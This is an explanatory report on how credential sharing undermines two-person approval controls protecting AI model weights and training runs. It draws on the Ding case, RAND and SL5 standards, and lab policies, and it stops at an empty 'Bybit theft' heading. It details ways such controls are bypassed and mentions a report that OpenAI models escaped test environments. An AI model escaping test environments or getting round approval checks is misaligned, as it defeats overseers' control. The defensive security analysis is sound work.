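# Credential sharing and the circumvention of multi-party controls in AI labs

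## What multi-party controls do, and what a shared credential does to them

Multi-party control is any rule that requires more than one person for a sensitive action. Banks apply such rules to large payments, and armed forces apply them to nuclear weapons. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have written them into their security frameworks to protect those models. The software or door lock that enforces the rule can't recognise people directly, so it relies on credentials, which are whatever it accepts as proof of identity: a password, a badge, a hardware key, a session token (the temporary pass that a browser holds after a login) or an API key (the equivalent for a program). Credential sharing is the use of one person's credential by another, whether the owner lent it, a team pooled it or somebody took it. It can cause the system to count one person as two or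 to record an absent person as present.

### The Ding case

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), a Google employee scanned the access badge of a colleague, Linwei Ding, at Ding's office building on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, while Ding was in China. The employee told Google that Ding had asked for the scans so that he would appear to be working from his office. Ding, a software engineer hired in 2019, worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres. He had not told Google that he had founded a start-up in China and was looking for investors.

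Google had a check for this kind of mismatch. It gathered badge times, login addresses and login confirmations in one database, and the indictment describes an "Impossible Location Signal" that alerts the security team when an employee's account connects from one place and their badge opens a door in another. But Google failed to flag the mismatch between the locations of Ding's laptop and his badge, according to The Wire China, a business magazine that covered the trial. On 8 December, one of the days when the colleague scanned the badge, a Google investigator questioned Ding by video about files he had just uploaded to a personal account. It was one in the morning where Ding was, and the investigator later testified that Ding had not seemed to be in the office. Ding signed a statement that he had deleted the material, and the investigator closed the case.

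Three weeks later, someone outside the company told Google that Ding had pitched his start-up at an investor event in Beijing. Investigators then watched footage from the building's entrance camera and saw another person scanning Ding's badge. They also searched his network history and found a much larger set of uploads from 2022 and 2023. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft. This is only partly right, because Google's own monitoring caught the small upload of December 2023, and the tip led it to the rest.

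In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which also requires an intent to benefit a foreign state or knowledge that the theft would do so. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his ruling that the evidence suggested Ding had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", which was not enough. The trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Rosen's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that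 the sentencing guidelines gave a range of zero to six months, which the judge thought too little. In October Ding was appealing his conviction.

Ding's intern, who scanned the badge, described the scans in court, so the evidence for them is stronger than an allegation. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that prosecutors told the jury Ding had used the scans to cover his tracks. But no count concerned the badge, so the jury could convict without deciding anything about it, and the verdict does not settle why Ding wanted the scans.

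The dates also limit what we can learn from the case. Ding copied the documents between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, and the first scan in the indictment came about seven months later. The government counted 1,255 documents and some 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*, and claimed 105 of the documents as trade secrets. He took them through his own account, and his job entitled him to read material of that kind. His lawyers argued that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents. The borrowed badge put false evidence of his presence into a log while he prepared to leave. It gave him no access to anything, and he did not need it to get past a second approver.

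The intern added that colleagues often did this for one another after Google began to require office attendance in 2023. Hers is the only testimony on this point, and she had some reason to make her own conduct sound ordinary. If she was right, Google's badge records were unreliable for reasons unrelated to theft, and an alarm based on them would have gone off for many people who only wanted to work from home.

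### What the controls protect

The documents that Ding took described how to build a supercomputer for training models, covering Google's AI chips and the hardware and software that link thousands of them. Multi-party controls at AI labs mostly protect model weights and training runs instead.

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Producing them takes months of work and a data centre full of chips, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills only two terabytes and can be copied onto a portable drive. Anyone who has a copy can pass it on and, with enough chips, run the model or retrain it to drop its safety behaviour. The lab still has the original but cannot recall the copy, so a control on weights has to work before the first copy leaves.

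A training run is the computation that produces or changes a model's weights, together with its code, data and settings. The main worry here is alteration, more than theft. Someone who slips documents into the training data, or edits the code that scores the model's answers, can change how the finished model behaves, which affects every product built on it. Engineers cannot find such a change by reading the weights, as they could find a bad line in an ordinary program. Tests may also miss it, since they mostly find behaviour that somebody thought to test for. The best time to catch the change is before the run starts, when a second person can read the altered code or data.

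### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication verifies who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person may do. At Google, the badge reader and the login page handled authentication, while the rule that only staff with related duties could open certain sensitive files was a form of authorisation. Authorisation depends on authentication because permissions belong to an account, and whoever operates the account has them.

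Google also required two-factor authentication, in which a user gives a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, along with the password. One person supplies both proofs, so this is not a two-person rule, despite the similar name. It protects well against a stranger who has guessed a password, but much less against a colleague to whom the owner has given both proofs.

Labs build multi-party control from a few standard parts. Under a two-person rule, also called dual authorisation, two authorised people must approve or be present for the same action. For example, if an engineer asks to copy weights out of the secure cluster, the copy does not start until a second engineer approves. Separation of duties divides a task into steps that different people must carry out, so the researcher who writes a change to the training code cannot also launch the run. A quorum is the number of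 approvers required out of a larger group, such as any three of five named key holders to unlock the backup copy of the weights. The access log records which account did what, when and from where. An entry might show that an account opened the weights folder at 2:14 a.m. from a particular laptop.

### Two accounts or two people

When an approval reaches the system, the software checks that the request and the approval came from valid accounts, that the two accounts are different, and that the second is on the list of approvers. If so, the action goes ahead. These checks cover only the accounts, but the rule is meant to ensure that two people each look at the real action, understand it and are free to refuse.

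The official definitions have the same gap. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *two-person control* as continuous surveillance by at least two authorised individuals, "each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures", so both people must be present and competent. NIST's catalogue of security controls, in the passage that G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* reproduces, treats two-person control as another name for dual authorisation, which requires only "the approval of two authorized individuals". An approver who doesn't know what the command does would meet this second definition but not the first. A lab that says it has two-person control may mean either, and the weaker version is far easier to enforce in software.

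Suppose one employee in a hundred would misuse the weights if given the chance. The chance that two employees picked at random would both do so is about one in ten thousand, provided neither influences the other. If one employee can use both credentials, the chance goes back up to one in a hundred. The lab still believes it is one in ten thousand, and may have relaxed other precautions as a result.

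Credential sharing weakens a quorum by degrees, while the written rule stays the same. The useful measure is the smallest number of people who together can use enough credentials to meet the quorum. Under a three-of-five rule with no sharing, that number is three. If one key holder can also use a colleague's credential, she needs only one of the other three key holders to join her, and the number falls to two. If she can use two colleagues' credentials, she can act alone.

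### Four ways in which accounts and people come apart

The simplest case is a loan. An approver going on holiday leaves her hardware key with the colleague whose requests she normally reviews, and he then approves his own requests. Both know about the loan and have a reason to keep quiet. The loan of Ding's badge was unusual because the owner gained from it and the borrower, an intern, apparently gained nothing. It also involved some deceit, since the intern testified that Ding had not told her he was going to China to raise money for a start-up.

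A credential can also be used without its owner's consent, as when somebody steals a password, copies a session token or sits down at an unlocked laptop. The effect on the rule is the same as with a loan, because one person again acts through two accounts. But the owner has nothing to hide, so if anyone asks about an approval in her name, she will probably say she never gave it, whereas someone who lent her credential may well say she did.

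In the third case, the approver uses her own account and means to approve, but somebody has misled her about what she is approving. The request may describe a routine transfer to an internal test team when the files are going somewhere else, or a caller may pretend to be an executive with an urgent need. Security staff use the term social engineering for deceiving or pressuring a person into giving access or approval. Two people take part, but only one knows what the action is. Stronger authentication of the approver would not prevent this, because her identity is genuine.

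Finally, an approver may collude, knowingly agreeing to an action for a bad reason, or may approve the request without checking it, because he trusts the colleague who asked or because it is the fortieth request of the day. The results look alike from outside, but the remedies differ. To reduce collusion, NIST suggests rotating the duty among approvers, which makes it harder for the same two people to keep colluding. Rotation does little to prevent careless approvals if the next approver is just as busy.

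The approval log alone would look much the same in all of these cases, with a request from one authorised account and an approval from another. The cases differ in whether the entry is true and where else an investigator might find evidence.

| What happened | Is the log right about who acted? | Where a trace may lie |
|---|---|---|
| The owner lent the credential | No | Both accounts active on one device; the owner on leave or in another place; camera footage |
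| Someone took the credential | No | An unfamiliar device or location; the owner's denial |
| Someone deceived the approver | Yes | A difference between the action described in the request and the action carried out |
| The approver colluded | Yes | Messages or payments between the two; the same pair recurring |
| The approver did not look | Yes | Approval within seconds; an approver who never refuses |

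A company can detect a lent or stolen credential by comparing the log with a record that does not depend on that credential. Google had such records for Ding. His laptop's network address placed him in China while his badge placed him in California, and the entrance camera could show which was right. But investigators looked at the footage only after the tip, 25 days after the first badge scan in the indictment. The Wire China's account of the trial suggests that Google was slow to notice Ding's activities in general partly because its monitoring systems collected so much data. One recorded about three trillion data points a day on employees, and another recorded six million uploads and downloads.

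Deception leaves a trace only if the system records both what the requester said would be done and what was actually done. Many approval tools record only the request and the approval. When the approver colludes or doesn't pay attention, every field in the log can be accurate. The timing of approvals may raise suspicion, but an investigator will usually have to ask the approver what he thought he was approving, and why, to learn whether he judged the request.

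## What labs have promised and what is known of their practice

A second approval takes time, so a lab can't require one for every action and has to pick the actions that matter most. Outside experts have published two detailed proposals that help with this choice. Several labs have described their own rules, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union have added broader duties. The proposals are much more specific than the labs' promises, and there is little public evidence of what labs do in practice.

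### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of the subject use a scale from the American research organisation RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources and estimated what a lab would need to withstand each group. Security level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professional hackers who make a moderate effort. SL3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee. SL4 should stop the ordinary operations of leading state hacking groups, and SL5 should stop the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Each level includes all the measures from lower levels. RAND based its lists of measures on interviews with about thirty experts, including security staff at AI labs, and offers them as a rough guide, not a certification standard.

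At SL1, each employee must already have their own device and account and may not share either, and a log records which account opened the weights and when. At SL2, staff must use a hardware key for every sensitive action, or use it again after a short interval such as 60 seconds. This limits what someone can do at a colleague's unlocked laptop, but it doesn't help if the colleague has lent the key as well. SL2 does not aim to stop insiders, whom RAND describes as one of the biggest risks to a system at that level, so a lab that says it meets SL2 is not claiming to be secure against its own staff.

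RAND's rules on how many people can access the weights or must approve an action begin at SL3. At most 100 people could run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits how much data comes out, at most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could copy them. Nobody would have standing access. Every full copy would need the approval of several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. At least two people would have to approve any change to sensitive code, including the code that controls access to the weights, and security staff would review other sensitive actions before they went ahead. RAND calls it critical that nobody can get around the two-approver rule, for instance by using a feature that forces a change through.

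Limiting the number of people with access also makes credential sharing easier to detect. If 20 people can both request and approve a copy, 190 pairs of accounts can satisfy a two-person rule. With 100 people there are 4,950 pairs, and a security team will find it much harder to notice that one pair is behaving oddly. Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile.

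One SL4 measure directly addresses the problem of one person behind two accounts. Changes to the code that controls access to the weights must wait between proposal and approval, for at least 24 hours in RAND's example, so that several people have time to see and block them. RAND's stated reason is that an attacker who controls several employees' devices could otherwise propose and approve a change overnight. SL4 also calls for guards and electronic systems at the machines that hold the weights, so that neither one person nor two together can reach them without further approval. At SL5, nobody works with the system alone.

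RAND studied the theft of weights but not their integrity, so its levels only partly help a lab that fears tampering with a training run. The levels also covered little know-how until *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended them to the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. The documents that Linwei Ding took from Google were largely of this kind. Such knowledge is held in code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give it away in conversation, where there is no request for a second person to approve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalisation, where each employee sees only part of the whole, and add insider-threat programmes from level 3.

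### The draft standard for the highest level

In 2024 RAND judged that no lab could yet reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025, wants labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft, adds requirements to NIST's catalogue of security controls. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft is not binding. The contributors it thanks include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, but being listed does not imply endorsement.

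The draft requires dual authorisation for privileged commands but lets each lab decide which commands those are, with emphasis on operations that involve the protected models or their encryption keys. For any operation on the weights, at least one of the two approvers must be a custodian, a person in the highest of five staff tiers, so two junior engineers cannot approve each other's requests. An attacker would need a custodian's credential or help, which makes custodians the obvious targets. A lab with very few custodians will also have trouble finding one at night or during holidays, when the temptation to lend a credential is greatest.

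The draft sets a stricter rule for Red Zones, the rooms where staff can reach protected information. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Only custodians may enter without an escort, and a custodian must accompany everyone else, including suppliers' staff and employees of the second-highest tier. This is closer to the NIST glossary's idea of two-person control, in which each person watches the other, than to two approvals on a screen.

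Every entrance to a Red Zone would have a vestibule, a small space between two interlocking doors, with a sensor to detect tailgating (following a colleague through an open door). Thiergart and colleagues expect the vestibules to prevent credential sharing too, but that depends on which proofs of identity the lab chooses. Under the draft, employees would need more than one, but if these are a badge and a PIN, an employee can lend the badge and reveal the PIN. A fingerprint is much harder to lend. A vestibule with a fingerprint reader would have stopped the intern who scanned Ding's badge.

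The five tiers also determine how closely the lab vets and watches people. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The lab also interviews candidates for the top two tiers and their references. It repeats screening every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest. From the third tier upwards, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and from the fourth they must also give notice of travel. Custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. The limits on second jobs would have covered Ding's undisclosed start-up, but such limits work poorly against someone willing to hide what he is doing.

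Thiergart and colleagues doubt that such vetting is enough. A company can use only the records that private firms may lawfully consult, and they call private vetting "inherently limited". They leave open whether labs will need the government's help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. They also argue that weak vetting makes dual authorisation more important. That is true as long as the two approvers are independent, but an intelligence service that can get one recruit past the screening may also get a second one through.

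### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic has published an unusually full account of its rule on access to model weights. In October 2024 it described a plan, which it called non-binding, to end standing high-privilege access to weights and require more than one person to authorise temporary access. In May 2025, when it released the model Claude Opus 4, it reported that the control was in place. With that release it also brought in its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, part of a company scale that ties safeguards to what a model can do. Level 3 is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction.

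Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how employees get access to model weights. An employee authenticates with a physical security key, writes a justification and gets authorisation from a second party at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. Code repositories that hold weights or security infrastructure have related protections, including extra review of some changes and cryptographic signatures that tie each change to an author. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the environments where the weights are kept, so that copying a large amount takes longer and is easier to notice.

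The expiry date prevents old permissions from piling up. Anthropic makes the modest claim that the takeover of any one account becomes less likely to expose the weights. The company does not explain how it ensures that the two parties are independent, or what the second must check before approving. Its list of remaining work includes "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some exceptions or bypasses existed in May 2025. Anyone assessing such a control should ask for the list of exceptions early, because a two-person rule does not protect against access that bypasses it.

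In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve these ASL-3 measures and to announce changes in its Risk Reports. These are regular public accounts, with some passages redacted, of the risks from its models and its precautions against them. Anthropic also plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work in one place and have AI search them for security threats, including worrying behaviour by insiders, a group in which it includes its AI systems. This would add a check on approvals after they are given, though the cases in section 1 show that careless or collusive approvals can look ordinary in a log.

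### Other labs and the law

Other large labs have said less about who must approve what. OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that it required approval from more than one party before granting access to storage holding sensitive weights. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommends SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. RAND's rules on multiple approvers begin at SL3, so a lab can follow the recommendation for the first group without them. Meta's February 2025 framework restricts its most dangerous models to a small number of experts. xAI's August 2025 framework aims to protect critical model information from motivated thieves who lack state backing. Both frameworks state a goal without specifying an approval procedure.

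California law addresses insiders more directly than some of these documents do. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The law does not specify how many people must approve an action. But the state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, so a lab that writes a two-person rule into its framework turns a voluntary practice into a legal duty. The risk of fines also gives a lab's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

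Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can comply. Meta declined to sign the code. Companies that sign must defend against insider threats, restrict access to unreleased weights to people who need it, and run background checks on those people.

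The document that binds a lab may be separate from its safety policy. Anthropic, for example, says it deals with the specific requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. An assessor should read both the policy and the frameworks and ask about any control that appears in only one.

### Which actions need a second person

The two expert proposals and Anthropic's published rules overlap enough to help with the choice. The table compares them on five actions a lab has to decide about.

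| Action | RAND | Thiergart and colleagues | Anthropic, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read weights | Security review and limits on numbers from SL3; never alone at SL5 | Two approvers, one of them a custodian | A second party approves each request for access |
| Export or copy weights | Several approvers, including a senior executive, from SL3 | Two approvers, one of them a custodian | The same approval, plus limits on outgoing data |
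| Change a training run | Outside the scope, except for code that can reach the weights | Tested and signed code where the weights are; the lab decides what else needs two people | Extra review of some code changes |
| Change access rules | Two approvers for security code from SL3; a waiting period at SL4 | The lab decides | Extra review of some changes to security infrastructure |
| Delete logs | Logs that nobody can edit from SL2; protected in hardware at SL4 | The lab decides | Central logging; no approval rule given |

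Copying the full weights is the action that most needs a second approver, and probably a third. The lab can't undo the harm from an illicit copy, and legitimate copies, such as those for a new data centre, are rare enough that delaying them matters little. Fixing the number and destination of the copies in advance, as RAND suggests, also gives the approvers something definite to check.

Requiring approval to read the weights is harder, because many researchers use them every day and would soon be approving one another's requests without looking. It is better to reduce the number of requests. RAND suggests letting researchers run their code next to the weights but limiting each researcher to a small amount of output, for example 1 gigabyte a month. A model with a trillion weights, compressed to four bits per weight, fills about 500 gigabytes, so copying it all through one account would take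 about 42 years. Someone who could use fifty accounts would need only ten months, so RAND also wants a firm limit on how many accounts receive such an allowance.

Changes to access rules need at least as many approvers as the most sensitive action those rules protect. Otherwise an administrator can add a second account to the list of approvers, or lower the quorum to one, and then satisfy the rule alone. None of the documents puts it quite this way, but it follows from RAND's warning about bypasses. The same requirement applies to issuing replacement hardware keys, since anyone who can issue one can impersonate a colleague.

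A two-person rule is poorly suited to protecting logs, because two colluding employees could approve the deletion of the entries that show what they did. RAND proposes storage that accepts new entries but allows no edits, which leaves no deletions for employees to approve. A lab can let old entries expire on a fixed schedule.

The frameworks give the least help with training runs. Engineers change code, data and settings many times a day, and a second person can't study every change closely. So the lab has to decide which changes could alter a model's behaviour in ways that later tests would miss, and require a careful review of those.

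### Who counts as an insider

A lab also has to decide whom the rule should stop. *Insider* normally covers anyone with legitimate access, including contractors and the staff of partner companies. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard used a narrower definition, which affects what its two-party control was meant to achieve.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, the month the company activated ASL-3. It changed a footnote so that the ASL-3 standard excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them. According to Anthropic's record of changes, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" before then.

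The definitions, as Anthropic reprints them, classify insiders by their access to systems that process weights rather than by their skill. A basic insider has no permanent or temporary access to these systems, while a sophisticated insider has access or can ask for it. A skilled hacker in the finance department without such access would therefore count as a basic insider.

The people who use the two-party control can request access to weights, which makes them sophisticated insiders under this definition, and the ASL-3 standard did not promise to stop them. Anthropic claimed that the control protects against someone taking over an employee's account, which is a different threat from a dishonest employee. The control may well hinder a dishonest engineer too, but the 2025 text does not commit Anthropic to that. RAND counts disgruntled employees among the attackers that SL3 should withstand,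 so ASL-3 and SL3 are not equivalent, despite their similar names.

Critics then asked how the policy treated cloud providers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on a discussion forum, points out that the policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and argues that these include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three offer Anthropic's models through their clouds. The promise applies to a provider's engineers if they count as outsiders, but not if they count as sophisticated insiders.

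The policy's wording supports both readings. Its list of attackers in scope includes "internal employees", which suggests that only Anthropic's own staff are insiders. But the definition of a sophisticated insider depends on access to systems that process weights, which a cloud provider's administrator may have. Anthropic staff replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in cloud environments as it does elsewhere. Anthropic's report also lists requirements for partners, including code review by more than one person, approval controls for access to model deployments, audit logs and protection against insiders. This answers the charge that the company had ignored its partners, but the public documents contain no test of whether a determined administrator at one of them could reach the weights.

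Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, a complete rewrite from February 2026, moved away from fixed safety levels with a list of attackers in scope. It separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the recommendations go much further on insiders than the old standard did. Version 3.4 recommends that, once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, a developer be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, could not use that AI to do significantly more catastrophic harm.

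Anthropic says that it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, though it has made some commitments that depend on what competitors do. Its own plan at that threshold includes the central logs and AI monitoring described above, along with ambitious security research projects. Anthropic thus treats malicious insiders as a more serious problem in the newer text than it did in the 2025 footnote, but it makes no firm public promise about them.

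### What outsiders know about practice

Most of this information comes from the labs themselves. Anthropic had outside auditors examine its initial design for ASL-3 and says they suggested important improvements, but it did not publish their findings. It also did not say how many people could request access to weights or what share of requests approvers refused. That share would be one of the few outside clues to whether approvers really judge the requests.

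Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (November 2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that staff had raised concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. These employees thought the controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about the company's technology. Some came away from these talks believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

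The complaints were mainly about how much each employee could see. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could read the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a fuller version of the Reuters story, the amount of code may once have deterred some thieves. Its size no longer protects it, because AI agents can now search that much material quickly.

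OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. A spokeswoman said that the company invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. If the reply is accurate, the complaints are compatible with the company's rule on weights, because a lab can require several approvers for access to its weights while letting hundreds of employees read how it builds its models. The Reuters story, whose sources are anonymous, contains no allegation that anyone got around an approval for weights.

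The complaints gained weight on 13 October 2026, when the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, who was charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an employee AI tool to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. No court has decided the case, and his lawyers did not respond to a request for comment. As AsiaOne describes the filing, the alleged conduct involved neither a borrowed credential nor a request for model weights. Like Ding, Alfozan is accused of misusing access that his job gave him, and a rule requiring a second person to approve access to the weights would not have applied to any of the alleged conduct.

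The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned executives about security months before OpenAI's models escaped from test environments. Executives told them that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The warnings concerned the tests, not access to weights, but an approver who holds up a training run the week before a release will face the same argument.

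In August 2026 a senior OpenAI executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. The company also says it has restricted access to sensitive work. The older complaints from staff may therefore not reflect its present controls, but a transfer on that scale suggests that those complaints had some merit.

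## Building an approval step that takes two people

Suppose a lab has copied a model to a new cluster, where it gives slightly wrong answers. An engineer suspects the copying damaged some of the weights and needs to compare them with the originals. She can't open either copy on her own authority, so she requests temporary access, which a colleague must approve. The design of this approval step determines how hard it is for one person to complete it alone.

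Google calls such a step multi-party authorisation and describes it in detail in *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, a chapter of *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). The chapter is about the computers that run Google's services, and its advice is based more on experience than on measurements, but most of it also applies to model weights.

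### What the engineer asks for

If the lab had given the engineer standing access, she would never have had to wait, but anyone who got hold of her credential could have used that access at any hour, with no second person involved. Barrett and colleagues give an example in which nobody has permanent access to a company's most sensitive data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, advises labs to avoid credentials that stay valid indefinitely.

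Engineers can get temporary access on a schedule, such as during their on-call week, or by requesting it when they need it. Scheduled access suits urgent repairs at night, but it also lets anyone who borrows the on-call engineer's credential reach the weights all week without approval. Access on request is therefore the better default for weights.

The engineer then has to give a reason. A free-text box lets her explain an unusual problem, but it also lets her type only "debugging". Google asks for a "structured justification", which is a reference to a bug report, ticket or customer case. Software can check that the ticket exists, is assigned to her and concerns this model. She could still open a false ticket, but that would leave a record in a second system, where colleagues on the project might see it. A lab can ask for both a reference for the software to check and a sentence or two for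 the approver to read.

The most important choice at this stage is how broad an action the requester may ask for. If she asks for an open session on the machine that holds the weights, she can type any command, and the approver can judge only whether he trusts her. If she asks to run a program that compares two sets of weights and lists the blocks that differ, he knows almost exactly what will happen. Barrett and colleagues recommend building many small, well-defined functions like this one, because an approver can then be much more confident about what he is authorising. Such functions also make it harder to mislead him.

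Somebody has to write those functions, though, and they will not cover every new fault. For such cases Google's engineers suggest a proxy, a closely monitored machine between the engineer and the system. It can block dangerous commands and require a colleague's approval for every other command.

### Who receives the request

The system should choose who approves an engineer's request. If she chooses the approver herself, she will probably pick someone who knows the work and answers quickly, but she could just as easily pick an accomplice or a colleague whose security key she keeps in her desk.

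Choosing the approver at random works well against a requester with one accomplice, provided that she gets only one draw. In a group of 20 people who can all approve, the accomplice has a 1 in 19 chance of receiving her request. But if she can withdraw the request and resubmit it for a new draw each time, she has a 64% chance of reaching the accomplice within 19 attempts. A resubmitted request should therefore go back to the same approver, and the log should include withdrawals. If the approver doesn't answer within a fixed time, the system can pass the request to someone else, but it should log that too. A requester who wants a different approver may wait to submit until the first one is away.

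A randomly selected approver may come from a distant team and not know whether the comparison makes sense. Barrett and colleagues describe the same difficulty in choosing people to review logs. A reviewer has to understand what an action does and why a colleague needed it, which favours a teammate, but a teammate may also be a friend. A reasonable compromise is to draw from a trained group who know the systems and work outside the requester's team. This still leaves the problem of how to check that they are independent of the requester.

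Approvers also need to be able to refuse requests. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel comfortable rejecting one from a manager, or from someone standing over the engineer's desk, and that if people can't say no, "the system is of little value". They suggest letting the engineer refer an approval to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of all approvals. Choosing approvers at random also helps a little, since the requester doesn't know in advance whom to pressure.

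### Proving that the approver is there

The approver is probably already logged in when the request arrives. If the system accepted his open session, he could approve with one click, but so could anyone at his unlocked laptop or malicious software running on it. Asking him to authenticate again prevents this and takes a few seconds. NIST's authentication guidelines of July 2025 use the term *authentication intent* for requiring the user to respond explicitly to each request, for example by pressing a button on a hardware key. Facial recognition may not be enough, because the camera can recognise him while he is doing something else.

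Most hardware keys now use passkeys. A passkey is a pair of linked numbers, one secret and one public. The service holds the public number and sends the approver's device a random challenge. The device signs the challenge with the secret number, and the service checks the signature. The device also ties its answer to the service's web address, so an answer given to an impostor's page won't work on the real one. An impostor can pass on a code that the approver types in, because the code isn't tied to an address. NIST therefore counts only cryptographic methods as resistant to phishing, meaning that they protect users even when they aren't paying attention.

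Resistance to phishing doesn't stop people from lending their passkeys. How easily a second person can use a passkey depends on where its secret number is stored. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (Büttner and Gruschka, 2025) distinguishes four cases.

| Kind of passkey | Where the secret is | How someone else could use it | Can the owner take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device-bound | In one device | By borrowing the device and learning its PIN | Yes, by recovering the device and changing the PIN |
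| Synced | On all the owner's devices, through a password manager | By getting into one of the devices or the manager's account | Only if nobody has copied it |
| Shared | In another user's account as well | From their own device | No; the owner must assume that it is permanent |
| Exported | In a file | By opening the file | No |

Approvers should have only device-bound passkeys. The main drawback is that an approver who loses his device is locked out until the lab registers another. *FIDO2 the Rescue?* (2023) points out that a hardware key can't be lent remotely and that only one person can use it at a time. An owner who lends his only key therefore can't use it himself, which deters lending unless he has a spare. The standard allows several keys per account, so the lab should know how many each approver has.

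A passkey locked inside the approver's laptop is more awkward to lend than a small hardware security key, because he would have to hand over the laptop. But he also uses the laptop for email and browsing, which makes his approval easier to attack.

A fingerprint reader on the key makes lending harder still. However, NIST requires that users always have an alternative to biometrics, and its guidelines allow readers to reject the rightful owner in up to 5% of attempts, so most of these keys will need a fallback. If the fallback is a PIN, the key would be easy to lend again. For the few people who approve access to weights, a lab could instead have a guard check the approver's face.

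### Tying the approval to the action

When the approver answers an ordinary login challenge, he signs a random number. His signature proves that someone used his key, but it doesn't identify what he approved. If the approval system records his decision in a database next to the request, anyone who can edit the database could change the request after he approves it.

It is safer for the approver to sign the request itself. The software writes the request in a fixed format that lists the requester, the model, the program to run, the machine, the start time, the duration and a serial number. It then computes a hash, a short string that changes completely if any part of the text changes, and the approver's key signs the hash. Before the system that guards the weights carries out an action, it computes the action's hash and compares it with the signed one. If someone has changed the machine or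 extended the duration from four hours to forty, the hashes don't match and the system blocks the action. The serial number prevents anyone from using the same approval twice. This method is somewhat less convenient, since the engineer has to settle the details beforehand and get a new approval for even a small correction.

With this method the system carries out only what the approver signed. He may still have seen something else on his screen.

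### The Bybit theft

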